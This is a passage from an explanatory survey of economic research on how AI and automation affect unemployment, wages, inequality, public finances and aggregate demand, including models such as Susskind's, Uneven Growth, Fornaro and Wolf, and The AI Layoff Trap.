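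Unemployment still rises by 8.5 points when AI and human workers cost the same and each AI system sends one application per period instead of five. The simulation also gives reason to doubt that laws against dismissal would fully protect employment. When AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, 12.2 fewer people have jobs, and ruling out dismissals reduces the loss to 5.0.

The size of these effects is weak evidence about real labour markets, and Fofanah does not claim otherwise. Unemployment in the main version of the model is about 32 percent with AI, which implies about 28 percent without it. With so many people out of work, wages would normally fall, but in this model they cannot. The supply of AI applicants is also practically unlimited. Fofanah did not test AI that costs more than people. In that case, firms would often prefer the person, and the effect should shrink.

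The results also depend heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. When AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, the rise in unemployment ranges from 7.2 points if demand responds weakly to 0.3 points if it responds strongly. The 9.2-point result has a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.6 to 9.9 across the 30 runs, but this interval reflects only random variation between runs. It does not capture the uncertainty about demand, because every run uses the same assumptions.

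### When people stop looking

The flow formula leaves out people who stop looking for work. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites data from 2007 to 2011 on Americans who qualified for unemployment benefits and had been out of work for at least 26 weeks. Each month, 7.8 percent found a job and 9.3 percent left the labour force.

In Levy Yeyati's model, displaced workers leave the labour force when the queue for retraining is too long. They need instructors, courses and credentials, and the system can return at most 2.6 percent of the workforce to work each year. Without a queue, retraining takes about nine and a half months on average. If the queue already holds as many people as the system can retrain in two years, a new entrant needs more than two years to wait and retrain. Some workers then prefer to leave for good, for example by claiming a disability benefit or retiring early.

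Firms eventually automate 35 percent of tasks however fast they adopt AI. Only the speed differs:

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 percent of final adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement per year | 2.6 percent of the workforce | 8.75 percent |
| Displaced workers who leave for good | 8 percent | 26 percent |

About 31.5 percent of the workforce loses work on both the slower and the faster adoption path, but faster adoption raises the share of the workforce that permanently leaves the labour force from 2.5 to 8.2 percent. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path would produce more output overall only if AI's full gain in labour productivity reached 12 percent.

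The 8 percent figure comes from a January 2024 survey of displaced workers, which shows who was outside the labour force at the time but not who stayed out. Levy Yeyati also had no estimate of the economy's total retraining capacity and tried a range of values. With half the capacity, 24 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force under slow adoption and 45 percent under fast adoption. A faster transition plausibly makes more people leave, but the model cannot show how many.

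### Informal jobs instead of unemployment

In countries with weak unemployment insurance, displaced workers may take informal jobs, which labour law and social protection don't cover. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a typical Latin American economy in which half of all workers are informal. Only formal firms use AI, which they import. Workers move freely between the formal and informal sectors, and one flexible wage clears both, so there is no unemployment.

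Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers formal employment depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. In the model's main version, formal employment falls if the elasticity is above about 1.35. The threshold is higher than 1 because cheaper AI also leads formal firms to produce and invest more. At an elasticity of 1.5, formal employment falls and informal employment rises, while at 0.8 both rise. No direct estimates of this elasticity exist for Latin America.

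The effects are tiny, with deviations in formal employment adding up to −0.01 percent over five years when the price of AI falls by 1 percent and the elasticity is 1.5. The model's solution is an approximation that is accurate only for small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI became many times cheaper.

Wages rise in both cases, partly because richer households buy more from the informal sector. But the model has a single wage for formal and informal work, so a worker who moves from an office to a street stall loses no pay. It therefore omits one of the main harms of informal work, which is usually less productive and less secure.

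### Susskind's model of technological unemployment

Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, divides capital into two types. Traditional capital does its own tasks and makes workers more productive. Advanced capital does the same tasks as workers. Producing any good takes one task done by traditional capital and another done by either a worker or advanced capital. The labour share is

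labour share = ψ(1 − i)

where ψ is the share of spending on tasks that workers or advanced capital can do, and i is the share of goods for which advanced capital does them. If ψ is 0.5 and i is 0.8, workers receive 10 percent of income.

Advanced capital becomes steadily more productive and households keep investing in it, so i rises towards 1. The labour share and the wage fall towards zero. This outcome is worse than in the small task economy, where the wage settles at 1, or in Restrepo's model, where it stays positive.

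The difference comes from traditional capital, whose quantity is fixed in Susskind's model. Suppose there are 100 units of it, ψ is 0.5 and a worker does one unit of work. When people and machines together do 100 units of work, output is 100 and one more worker adds 0.5. When they do 10,000 units, output is 1,000 but one more worker adds only 0.05. As work becomes more plentiful relative to the traditional capital it requires, the owners of that capital gain and workers lose. Scarce land had a similar effect in the bread-and-wine economy.

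Despite the paper's title, nobody in the model looks for work and fails to find it. Everyone works, but in a shrinking range of tasks and for ever lower pay, until in the limit machines do everything. Susskind's later book discusses "frictional technological unemployment", in which workers cannot move into the jobs that exist. The Open Letters Review piece *A World Without Work by Daniel Susskind* objects that the book's argument assumes too much.

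The 2017 model also assumes that no new tasks appear for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo had argued that cheaper labour encourages firms to invent such tasks. Susskind asks why cheaper horses did not lead firms to invent new tasks for horses. The challenge is fair because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume without explanation that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new tasks. But Susskind likewise assumes that machines will keep improving at everything people do.

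### A planned decline of work

Korinek and Juelfs also ask how a society should divide work and income as machines produce more. They model a planner who maximizes total welfare and can redistribute income freely. The planner gives everyone the same consumption but assigns work only to people whose productivity is above a threshold. The threshold rises as machines produce more, because extra consumption becomes less valuable than leisure.

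The next table applies this to two people with the same logarithmic utility as before. If they worked all the time, one could produce $20,000 a year and the other $60,000. Survival again costs $10,000.

| Machine output per person | Consumption per person | Time worked by the less productive person | Time worked by the more productive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | 25 percent | 75 percent |
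| $10,000 | $30,000 | 0 | 67 percent |
| $40,000 | $50,000 | 0 | 33 percent |
| $70,000 | $70,000 | 0 | 0 |

The less productive person stops working first and is better off than the other until both have stopped. Korinek and Juelfs contrast this with welfare systems that push the least productive people into work. Some people would still work, even if they produced nothing, because they value the structure, company or meaning it provides. Public encouragement of work would make sense if working also benefited others, for example through political stability, or if people underestimated how much it benefits them. Korinek and Juelfs expect society to find better ways of providing these benefits in the long run.

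All of this depends on redistribution, which the planner can carry out at no cost. In a market economy, the result depends on who owns the machines. If the more productive person owned all of them, the less productive one would work 75 percent of the time and consume $15,000 a year, however much the machines produced.

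## How wages and capital income are distributed

A model with one kind of worker has only one wage, so it cannot show how pay differs between workers. In the earlier example, where machines do all cognitive work for free and nobody changes occupation, the average wage falls by 11 percent. That average combines cognitive workers, who lose all their pay, with other workers, who earn 78 percent more.

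To study inequality, economists have to add several kinds of worker and limits on how easily they change occupation. If the cognitive workers could all move to other work, everyone would earn the same and the losses would be shared. Economists also need to know who owns the capital. The example used for the wage identity had output per worker doubling from 100 to 200 while the labour share fell from 60 to 40 percent. With 100 workers, incomes would change as follows:

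| Who owns the capital | Income of a worker without capital | Income of an owner | Share of income going to the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | nobody is in this group | from 100 to 200 | 10 percent throughout |
| Ten of the workers | from 60 to 80 | from 460 to 1,280 | from 46 to 64 percent |

Output, the average wage and the labour share are the same in both rows, so a model that produces only those three numbers gives the same results for both societies.

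### Who lost tasks to earlier automation

In 2022, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much automation had contributed to wage inequality in the United States since 1980. They divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex. For each industry, they estimated how much automation had lowered the labour share, then assigned more of that loss to groups that did more of the industry's routine work.

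Suppose a group earns half its wages in car making, where automation has cut the labour share by 20 percent, and half in an industry without automation. If the group is twice as likely as other car workers to do routine jobs, its task loss is 0.5 × 2 × 20, or 20 percent. Managers in the same two industries might lose no tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to these differences in task loss. The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else affected the same groups at the same time, beyond what they controlled for. It also assumes that losing a task always hurts the group that did it, apart from any gain in productivity.

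### Losing simple tasks and losing expert ones

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks are left. They compare two occupations that computers changed a great deal:

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

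The wages are adjusted for inflation. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, which left them with more problem-solving. The tasks taken over from inventory clerks included the more expert ones, such as computing prices, which left counting, stocking and weighing.

The model behind this comparison has two main assumptions. The first is that experts can do every simpler task, but less expert workers cannot do the expert ones. The second is that each worker has to do every task in their occupation that machines don't do. For example, professionals file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense.

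Suppose an occupation requires simple tasks that 1,000 people can do and expert tasks that only 200 of them can do. If machines take over the expert tasks, all 1,000 people qualify, so more of them enter and pay falls. If machines take over the simple tasks instead, the 200 can spend all their time on expert work. They produce more and face no new competitors, so their pay rises.

To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that mostly occur in one field. When an occupation's tasks became a tenth of a standard deviation more expert over a decade, its pay rose by about 2 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent relative to other occupations. A 10 percent increase in the number of tasks, however, went with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent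 higher employment.

These results explain why pay often held up in routine occupations that were shrinking, which is hard to explain with simpler task models. But Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may instead have fallen because customers did not want much more of what the more productive workers could supply. They also could not tell how much of the wage change came from changes in who did the job. If the least expert accounting clerks left, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. The word-based measure is imperfect too, because it gives some executive jobs low scores for vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency".

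*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. A system that does an occupation's hardest tasks opens the occupation to more people and lowers its pay, while one that does the easiest tasks leaves fewer people able to do the work. A score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do therefore does not show whether its workers will gain or lose.

Employers can also change which tasks they combine into a job. Gans (2026) models this in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* and finds that, if the price of expertise stays the same, a job's pay depends on its most expert task. Rules that keep tasks together can preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert one whose workers used to do the automated task. Under such rules, a senior lawyer might keep their job while the firm stops hiring juniors.

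The mechanism is less useful for studying AGI. Autor and Thompson assume that machines do not automate the generic tasks almost anyone can do, such as greeting customers, so every occupation keeps some work. On the jagged path described earlier, once machines automate a group's last task, the group has no work left in which its expertise is scarce.

### Jobs that almost anyone can do

Technology can also lower pay without taking over any tasks. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) models firms that standardise work so that the result depends less on who does it. Warehouse workers, for example, once had to remember where products were, but now follow directions from a handheld device.

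In their model, a job's output is

output = z^s × q^(1−s)

where z is the quality of the firm's technology, q is how well the worker suits the job, and s is the share of tasks the firm has standardised. The next table shows two workers at a firm with a z of 9:

| Share of tasks standardised | Output of a worker with q = 1 | Output of a worker with q = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 percent | 3 | 6 |
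| 90 percent | 7.2 | 8.3 |

Both workers produce more as the firm standardises, but the better one's advantage shrinks from 300 to 15 percent. The firm can therefore hire almost anyone and fill a vacancy quickly. That makes an empty position more valuable to the firm and weakens the position of the worker who holds the job:

wage = (output − value of the vacancy) × e/(1 + e)

Here e is the percentage by which the firm's supply of workers rises when it pays 1 percent more. If e is 4, a worker produces $40 an hour and the vacancy is worth $5 an hour, the wage is $28. If standardisation then raises output to $44 and the value of the vacancy to $14, the wage falls to $24.

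Fukui and colleagues prove that this happens at firms with very good technology once they have standardised enough of their work. These firms also grow, because they fill vacancies faster. Retailing has similarly had strong productivity growth and weak wage growth, and large service firms no longer pay more than small ones.

Inventory clerks' pay also fell while their employment rose, but for a different reason. In Autor and Thompson's model, firms compete for workers, and pay falls because more people qualify for the job. In the standardisation model, pay can fall even as each worker produces more, because the firm keeps a larger share of the output.

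The effect on workers as a whole is less clear. If all firms are identical and all standardise, the labour share does not change. A restaurant can replace its cooks more easily, but the cooks can also find work at another restaurant more easily. The labour share falls if firms differ and the best ones standardise more. Even then, job seekers gain something because the lower-paid jobs are easier to get. The model also fixes the number of positions, so it cannot show whether standardisation creates or destroys jobs.

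### Why automation can raise the return to wealth

Differences between workers matter less for income once machines can do all their work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, contrasts three periods. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and most people earned just enough to live on. Labour then became the scarce input, and wages rose roughly 20-fold along with output. With AGI, labour would no longer be scarce, and most income would go to the owners of machines and other capital.

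*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) shows how automation can also make ownership more unequal. In its model, the return to wealth stays higher, whereas in textbook models, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem, it eventually goes back to a level set by people's patience.

The difference comes from the way people lose fortunes. Each year, a share p of households loses all its wealth, for example through a failed business or an heir who spends everything, and starts again with only its wages. Other households keep saving. The total amount of capital is steady when their saving replaces what the unlucky households lose:

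((r − ρ)/m) × (K + W/r) = pK

K is the capital stock, W is total annual wages and r is the return to wealth. The discount rate ρ measures impatience, and m measures how much households dislike changes in their consumption. W/r is the present value of future wages. Rearranging gives

r = ρ + p × m × net capital share

The net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. If this share rises, households have to build up wealth faster before they lose it, and they do so only if the return on wealth is higher.

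The same equation gives the capital supply schedule, which shows how much capital households hold at each rate of return. The next table uses the paper's values for p (4.5 percent a year) and m (2), with an invented discount rate of 4 percent:

| Return to wealth | Capital, as a multiple of total annual wages |
|---|---|
| 4 percent | 0 |
| 5 percent | 2.5 |
| 6 percent | 4.8 |
| 7 percent | 7.1 |
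| 8 percent | 10 |

If p were zero, households would supply any amount of capital at a 4 percent return. With p at 4.5 percent, firms that want more capital to automate have to pay a permanently higher return.

A small rise in the return can cancel out the gain to workers. With constant returns and competitive markets, small changes satisfy

productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth of the rental rate

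In the paper's example, productivity rises by 2.5 percent and the capital share is 34.5 percent. The average wage then rises by 3.8 percent if the rental rate of capital does not change, but falls by almost 1 percent if that rate rises from 11.5 to 12.5 percent.

This happens even though capital supply in the example is fairly elastic. A rise of one percentage point in the return brings in about 50 percent more capital, an elasticity of about 5.8 as defined earlier. In the small task economy, workers gained whenever the elasticity was above 0.74. Workers do worse here because automation raises productivity only slightly.

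### What the model implies for American incomes

Moll and colleagues applied an extended version of the model to the automation of routine work in the United States between 1980 and 2014. It has 100 groups of workers, and only some households can invest in businesses. In the long run, real wages fall by 10 percent for workers at the 25th percentile of the wage distribution and rise by 7 percent at the 95th. Total income, which includes income from capital, changes as follows:

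| Position in the income distribution | Change in income |
|---|---|
| Bottom half | down 5 to 10 percent |
| 50th to 80th percentile | roughly unchanged |
| Between the top 1 percent and the top 0.5 percent | up 20 percent |
| Top 0.1 percent | up 55 percent |

In the textbook version, where the return to wealth goes back to its old level, all these groups gain 10 to 18 percent. Whether the bottom half gains or loses therefore depends on the assumption about capital supply.

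The higher return raises top incomes much more than the fact that rich people already own more capital. In 1980, the top 1 percent of earners received 15.3 percent of capital income and 8.3 percent of labour income. Shifting one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would have raised their share of income by only 0.07 points. Their actual share rose from 10 to 20 percent by 2012. In the model, most of the increase at the top comes from successful investors who reinvest at a higher return for many years.

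Interest rates have fallen since 1980, which is an obvious objection. Moll and his co-authors reply that rich households mostly own businesses, and that the return to business capital rose by about one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, while safe rates fell. Many investors also borrow, so lower rates increased their returns.

The size of the effect is less certain because the calculation attributes the whole fall in the labour share since 1980 to automation. Higher mark-ups or lower taxes on capital would have produced the same concentration at the top if they had lowered the labour share by as much. The model also fails to match how quickly top incomes changed.

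In the simplest version of the model, where everyone earns the same wage, the top 1 percent receives 2.5 percent of income when the net capital share is 20 percent, 10 percent when it is 50 percent, and 40 percent when it is 80 percent. This relationship may not hold after AGI, because every fortune in the model starts with savings from wages. If wages became negligible compared with existing fortunes, people who had lost their wealth would have little chance of rebuilding it. The model also leaves out large inheritances that pass safely from one generation to the next, which could make ownership even more unequal.

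### Taxes, transfers and public services

Governments can change who receives the gains. In the example at the start of this section, ten workers own all the capital, and the income of each of the other 90 rises from 60 to 80 while output doubles. If the government taxed away a third of capital income and divided it equally, everyone would receive 40. Each worker without capital would then have 120 and each owner 920, exactly twice their old incomes.

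This calculation assumes that the tax does not reduce the amount of capital. If capital supply slopes upward, as in *Uneven Growth*, a lower after-tax return leads households to hold less capital, which reduces output and wages. The tax would still redistribute income, but total income would be lower.

Most governments now rely more on taxing labour. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, study what this means for the European Union. They start from the government's deficit before interest payments, as a share of the economy's output:

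deficit = E − t_L × s − t_K × (1 − s) − t_C × (1 − E) − other net revenue

E is spending on public services such as health care and education, s is the labour share, and t_L, t_K and t_C are the tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption. If labour is taxed at 40 percent and capital at 20 percent, a five-percentage-point fall in the labour share raises the deficit by one percent of output.

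In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. What happens to the deficit depends on how the government responds:

| | Public services grow with demand | Public services stay the same in real terms |
|---|---|---|
| Output | up 12 percent | up 14 percent |
| Public services | up 11.3 percent | unchanged |
| Deficit, as a share of output | up nearly 1 point | down 1.5 points |

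When services grow with demand, almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the lower tax on capital. Public services also become relatively more expensive, because they use more labour and wages rise, but this adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit. Growth would let governments expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, though people would want more than that.

The results are worse if foreigners own the additional capital, because much of the income is then not taxed domestically. The deficit can rise even if public services do not grow. This matters for countries that use AI but own few of the companies or data centres that supply it.

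Bastani and colleagues assume that transfers such as pensions grow as fast as the economy. If governments linked them to prices or wages instead, the savings would more than cover the increase in the deficit, but people who live on benefits would fall behind everyone else. Inequality could therefore increase greatly even if the budget were balanced.

The model has only one wage and no unemployment, so it leaves out the cost of supporting displaced workers. It also assumes capital is available at a fixed world price, which makes wages rise. If the capital stock is fixed instead, wages fall. The effects on the deficit are then smaller, but in the main scenario they go in the same direction.

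Optimal-tax models are used to find which taxes would redistribute income at the lowest cost. Bastani and colleagues cite the 2026 models of Korinek and Lockwood, in which government revenue pays for transfers to households. The same revenue must also fund public services that become more expensive as wages rise, so a full analysis would need to include both transfers and services.

### Bargaining power

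All these calculations treat wages before tax as the result of technology and markets, though the model of standardised work also gives some role to employers' power. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer reject this starting point. They blame slow wage growth in recent decades on policy decisions that shifted power from workers to employers, citing the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage as examples. They regard technology as largely a distraction from these causes.

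Competitive models cannot test this view, because in them a union or a minimum wage can only raise pay above a worker's marginal product, which eliminates jobs. But if employers pay less than the marginal product, a union could raise wages without making any worker unprofitable to employ.

Suppose a worker produces $40 an hour, could earn $20 elsewhere, and is difficult to replace. Any wage between $20 and $40 leaves both sides better off than ending the job, and bargaining power sets the wage within that range. If an AI system can do the same work for $25 an hour, the firm won't pay more than that for long, even if the worker has a strong union. If the system costs $15 an hour, the firm would rather use it than pay the worker $20, the least the worker would accept.

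Bargaining power may therefore explain much of the past behaviour of wages but offer workers little protection against machines that can do the whole job. Unions and voters could still influence how quickly firms adopt the machines, who owns them and how governments tax them. Most of the models described so far leave out these political decisions too.

Technology and bargaining power are also hard to separate in the data. *Study*, an MIT news article on later research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, reports that automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in US income inequality from 1980 to 2016. It also reports that firms often aimed automation at workers who earned more than similar workers elsewhere, which held down wages without improving productivity much. Strong unions or other bargaining power may explain some of those higher wages. If so, the same loss of income would count as an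 effect of automation in one study and a loss of bargaining power in another.

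## Whether demand holds up when wages shrink as a share of income

In most of the models described so far, firms can sell everything they produce. Many people doubt this and ask who will buy the goods if nobody earns wages. Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the worry with a parable that Tom Cunningham suggested, about an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to coconuts and may even be better off, because fish is cheaper. When machines take over coconuts too, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could then produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

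The argument has four premises:

1. AI takes over so much work that wages become a much smaller part of national income.
2. The owners who receive the rest spend less of it than workers would have spent.
3. Nobody else, such as investing firms, the government or foreign customers, buys what households no longer buy.
4. Firms respond to weak sales by producing less, instead of cutting prices until everything sells.

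The first premise, covered in earlier sections, does not require wages themselves to fall. The second is plausible because richer households save more of their income. Most disagreement is about the other two.

### The standard reply and what it requires

Economists usually reply that every dollar of output is somebody's income. Whatever firms do not pay workers goes to owners, who spend it on consumer goods or invest it in new machines and buildings. Total spending then matches output, and only the mix of products changes.

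The weak point in this reply is that saving and investment are different acts. An owner who puts money in a bank or buys existing shares has not bought any new goods. The reply holds only if someone else borrows that money and spends it.

The marginal propensity to consume is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Suppose it is 0.90 for workers and 0.40 for owners, and income equal to 10 percent of GDP moves from workers to owners. Workers cut their spending by 9 percent of GDP and owners raise theirs by 4 percent, so consumption falls by 5 percent of GDP.

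If nothing fills that gap, output falls by more than 5 percent, because firms that sell less also pay out less income. The next table starts from an output of 100 and a labour share of 60 percent:

| | Consumption | Other spending | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Nothing fills the gap | 56 | 30 | 86 |
| Investment or exports rise by 5 | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| The government moves the 10 back to workers | 70 | 30 | 100 |

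Imas works through a more extreme case, in which the labour share falls from 60 to 5 percent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. Some household spending does not depend on income, and cheaper goods raise it only from 38 to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output falls from 100 to 52.

Imas still considers negative growth unlikely, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way. But in the example, output drops below 100 as soon as the labour share is under 57 percent. A much larger fall is needed only if cheaper goods lead people to buy much more. If the spending that does not depend on income doubled, output would drop below 100 only once the labour share was under about 6 percent. Imas also argues, more convincingly, that people keep finding new things to want and that governments would probably act before output shrank.

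The example also assumes that nobody invests. Imas then adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output and would have to rise above 50 percent to keep output at 100. If firms instead keep investing 15 percent of whatever they sell, output falls to about 37.

In Korinek and Suh's model, households end up investing 56 percent of output, because the return on capital stays high once machines can do everything. A shortage of demand is therefore more likely when automation is partial and new machines soon run out of profitable uses. Even with full automation, though, building machines to make more machines is profitable only if someone eventually wants the final products.

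### When interest rates can close the gap

When spending is weak, central banks normally cut interest rates. Borrowing becomes cheaper, so firms invest more, and saving pays less, so owners consume more. The natural rate is the interest rate at which total spending is just enough for full employment. Central banks can restore demand as long as they can bring the actual rate down to the natural rate.

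Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model both a case where demand holds up and one where it doesn't. Workers in their model spend everything they earn. Capital owners enjoy being wealthy, so they save much of any extra income. Automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and, once firms have built enough capital, raises potential output by 10 percent.

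If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, actual output falls by 7 percent instead. Since workers spend all their wages, firms can sell everything only if owners also spend all their income, on consumption or investment. At the old interest rate, owners are willing to spend only 40. Output therefore falls to 93, where the owners' 43 percent share equals 40. Workers' income drops by about 12 percent, while owners' income does not change.

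If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10 percent and workers earn about 4.5 percent more than at the start. Fornaro and Wolf find two obstacles to this policy:

- **Inflation.** At first, automation reduces firms' demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through rising prices. The effect is strongest for "so-so" automation, because its productivity gains are small.
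- **The zero lower bound.** Central banks cannot push interest rates much below zero, because people can hold cash instead. Firms invest heavily in the first years, which raises the natural rate. Later it falls below its starting level, and if it falls below zero, the central bank can no longer restore full employment.

The second obstacle depends on where interest rates start. Fornaro and Wolf's equations imply that the natural rate eventually falls by about 0.8 percentage points. In their simulation, the return on safe bonds starts at only about 0.5 percent, so the natural rate drops below zero, but the real rate cannot. With inflation at 2 percent, a central bank could lower the real rate to −2 percent, which would be enough. A much larger fall in the labour share could still push the natural rate below −2 percent.

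American data fit this account, though they also fit others. *The R∗–Labor Share Nexus* (Sophia Cho and John Williams of the New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that the labour share of US businesses was between 60 and 65 percent from 1970 to 2000 and has since fallen to about 55 percent. Over the same period, its estimate of the real natural rate fell from between 2.5 and 4 percent to about 1 percent. Cho and Williams warn that these declines do not prove one caused the other. Slower growth and longer lives could have lowered both, and both might rise again if AI raised growth.

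Economists also disagree about whether automation raises or lowers the return on saving. In *Uneven Growth*, automation raises it permanently, whereas owners in Fornaro and Wolf's model want wealth for its own sake and keep saving even when returns are low. If *Uneven Growth* is right, excess saving is much less of a danger.

Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. Either policy lowers firms' costs, which reduces inflation, and raises the income of people who spend most of what they earn. But at full employment, the extra consumption leaves less output for investment.

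### The AI Layoff Trap

A central bank can respond to weak demand, but an individual firm has little reason to. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms will automate too much even if they all foresee the lost sales. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the cost savings, while its rivals bear most of the loss in sales when that worker spends less.

Their model has one industry with N identical firms. For each task, a firm pays either a wage w or a smaller amount c for AI, so automation saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and k measures how quickly the cost of integrating AI rises. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

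ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

These sales are spread evenly over all firms, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N. The share of tasks it automates, which cannot go below 0 or above 1, is

share automated by competing firms = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms cooperated to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss:

share automated by cooperating firms = (s − ℓ)/k

The two formulas differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. Competing firms automate too much whenever displaced workers lose income and there is more than one firm, unless both formulas give 0 or both give 1.

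The next table uses the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $100 per task. AI costs $30, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and k is $100, so s is $70 and ℓ is $35. Profit and income are averages over all tasks:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number that cooperate | 35 percent | $6.10 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 53 percent | $4.60 | $63.30 |
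| 7 | 65 percent | $1.60 | $54.50 |
| Very many | 70 percent | 0 | $51.00 |

When there are very many firms, they automate twice as much as they would if they cooperated, and their owners gain nothing from it. No firm can improve the outcome alone, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do.

Owners can even end up worse off than if AI did not exist. Suppose there are two firms, AI costs $80 per task and integrating it costs nothing. Automating a task saves a firm $20 and loses it $17.50 in sales, so both firms automate everything. Each then loses $35 in sales per task, because the other firm's automation also reduces its sales, and is $15 worse off. But this requires AI that is only slightly cheaper than workers. If AI costs $30, it saves $70 per task, more than the $35 in lost sales, so cooperating firms would automate everything as well. Competition therefore does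 not reduce owners' profits when AI is very cheap and easy to integrate, though workers still lose their pay.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether market forces would solve the problem:

- **Wages.** Layoffs push wages down, which makes automation less attractive. If the wage fell to $60, seven firms would automate 27 percent of tasks and cooperating firms 9 percent. The gap shrinks from 30 to 18 percentage points but does not close, and workers who keep their jobs earn less.
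- **Entry.** If new firms can enter freely, they do so as long as it is profitable. That usually increases the number of firms and widens the gap. In one special case, existing firms earn high profits without automating, because one more competitor would set off full automation and make its own entry unprofitable.
- **Better AI.** If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals. When all firms automate, these gains cancel out, but the expectation leads each of them to automate more.

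They also compare six policies. Applying their formulas to the example with seven firms gives:

| Policy | Excess automation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Retraining that raises the share of lost pay recovered from 30 to 65 percent | 15 |
| Universal basic income | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 30 |
| Giving all profits to workers | 26 |
| Agreement among five of the seven firms | 10 for those five, 30 for the others |
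| Tax of $30 on each automated task | 0 |

A tax on profits takes the same fraction of every gain, so it doesn't change how much automation is most profitable. An agreement between firms to limit automation is unstable because each firm earns more by breaking it. A tax on automation works because it equals the sales that a firm's rivals lose when it automates, and the revenue could pay for retraining. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad.

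A basic income fails in this comparison only because it does not change what firms do. It still addresses the original question of who will buy the goods, because it gives people money to spend.

### When owners spend their money in other industries

The basic model leaves out owners' spending on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include it, excess automation shrinks but does not disappear. If owners spend half their profits on these products, excess automation falls from 30 to 26 points.

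Total demand in the economy depends more on what happens to money that leaves the industry. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar somewhere in the economy, and owners and AI suppliers each spend 40 cents. In the example, each automated task costs workers $70 and reduces their spending by $63. The firm's owners gain $70 and the AI supplier receives $30, and together they spend $40 of that $100. Total spending therefore falls by $23 instead of $63. If at least $23 of the $60 they save pays for new investment, total spending does not fall.

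Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worse in an economy with several industries, because layoffs in one reduce sales in all the others. But owners' spending also reaches those other industries. Firms would still ignore their effect on rivals, though how much that matters depends on whether savings become investment. The model cannot show whether they do, because it covers a single period and has no interest rate.

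In the basic version of the model, each firm makes the same amount however many tasks it automates, so weaker spending lowers the price rather than production. The paper's measure of total losses adds up wages and profits in money terms but leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices, so it overstates the loss to society.

A fall in consumption would not by itself prove that the economy lacked demand, because consumption can fall even when firms sell everything they make. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which prices always adjust so that all output is sold. In one scenario, automation mainly displaces low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to become skilled, wears out older equipment faster and benefits few households. Consumption and the capital stock both end up lower than without automation.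 With higher productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, both end up higher. Bayraktar chose several key inputs instead of estimating them, so the results do not show which outcome is likelier.

### A dominant firm that produces less

Production can also fall because a powerful firm prefers to produce less. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which one firm is the only seller and the only employer. The total amount of capital is fixed, and the firm can use it either with workers or with a new automation technology that needs none.

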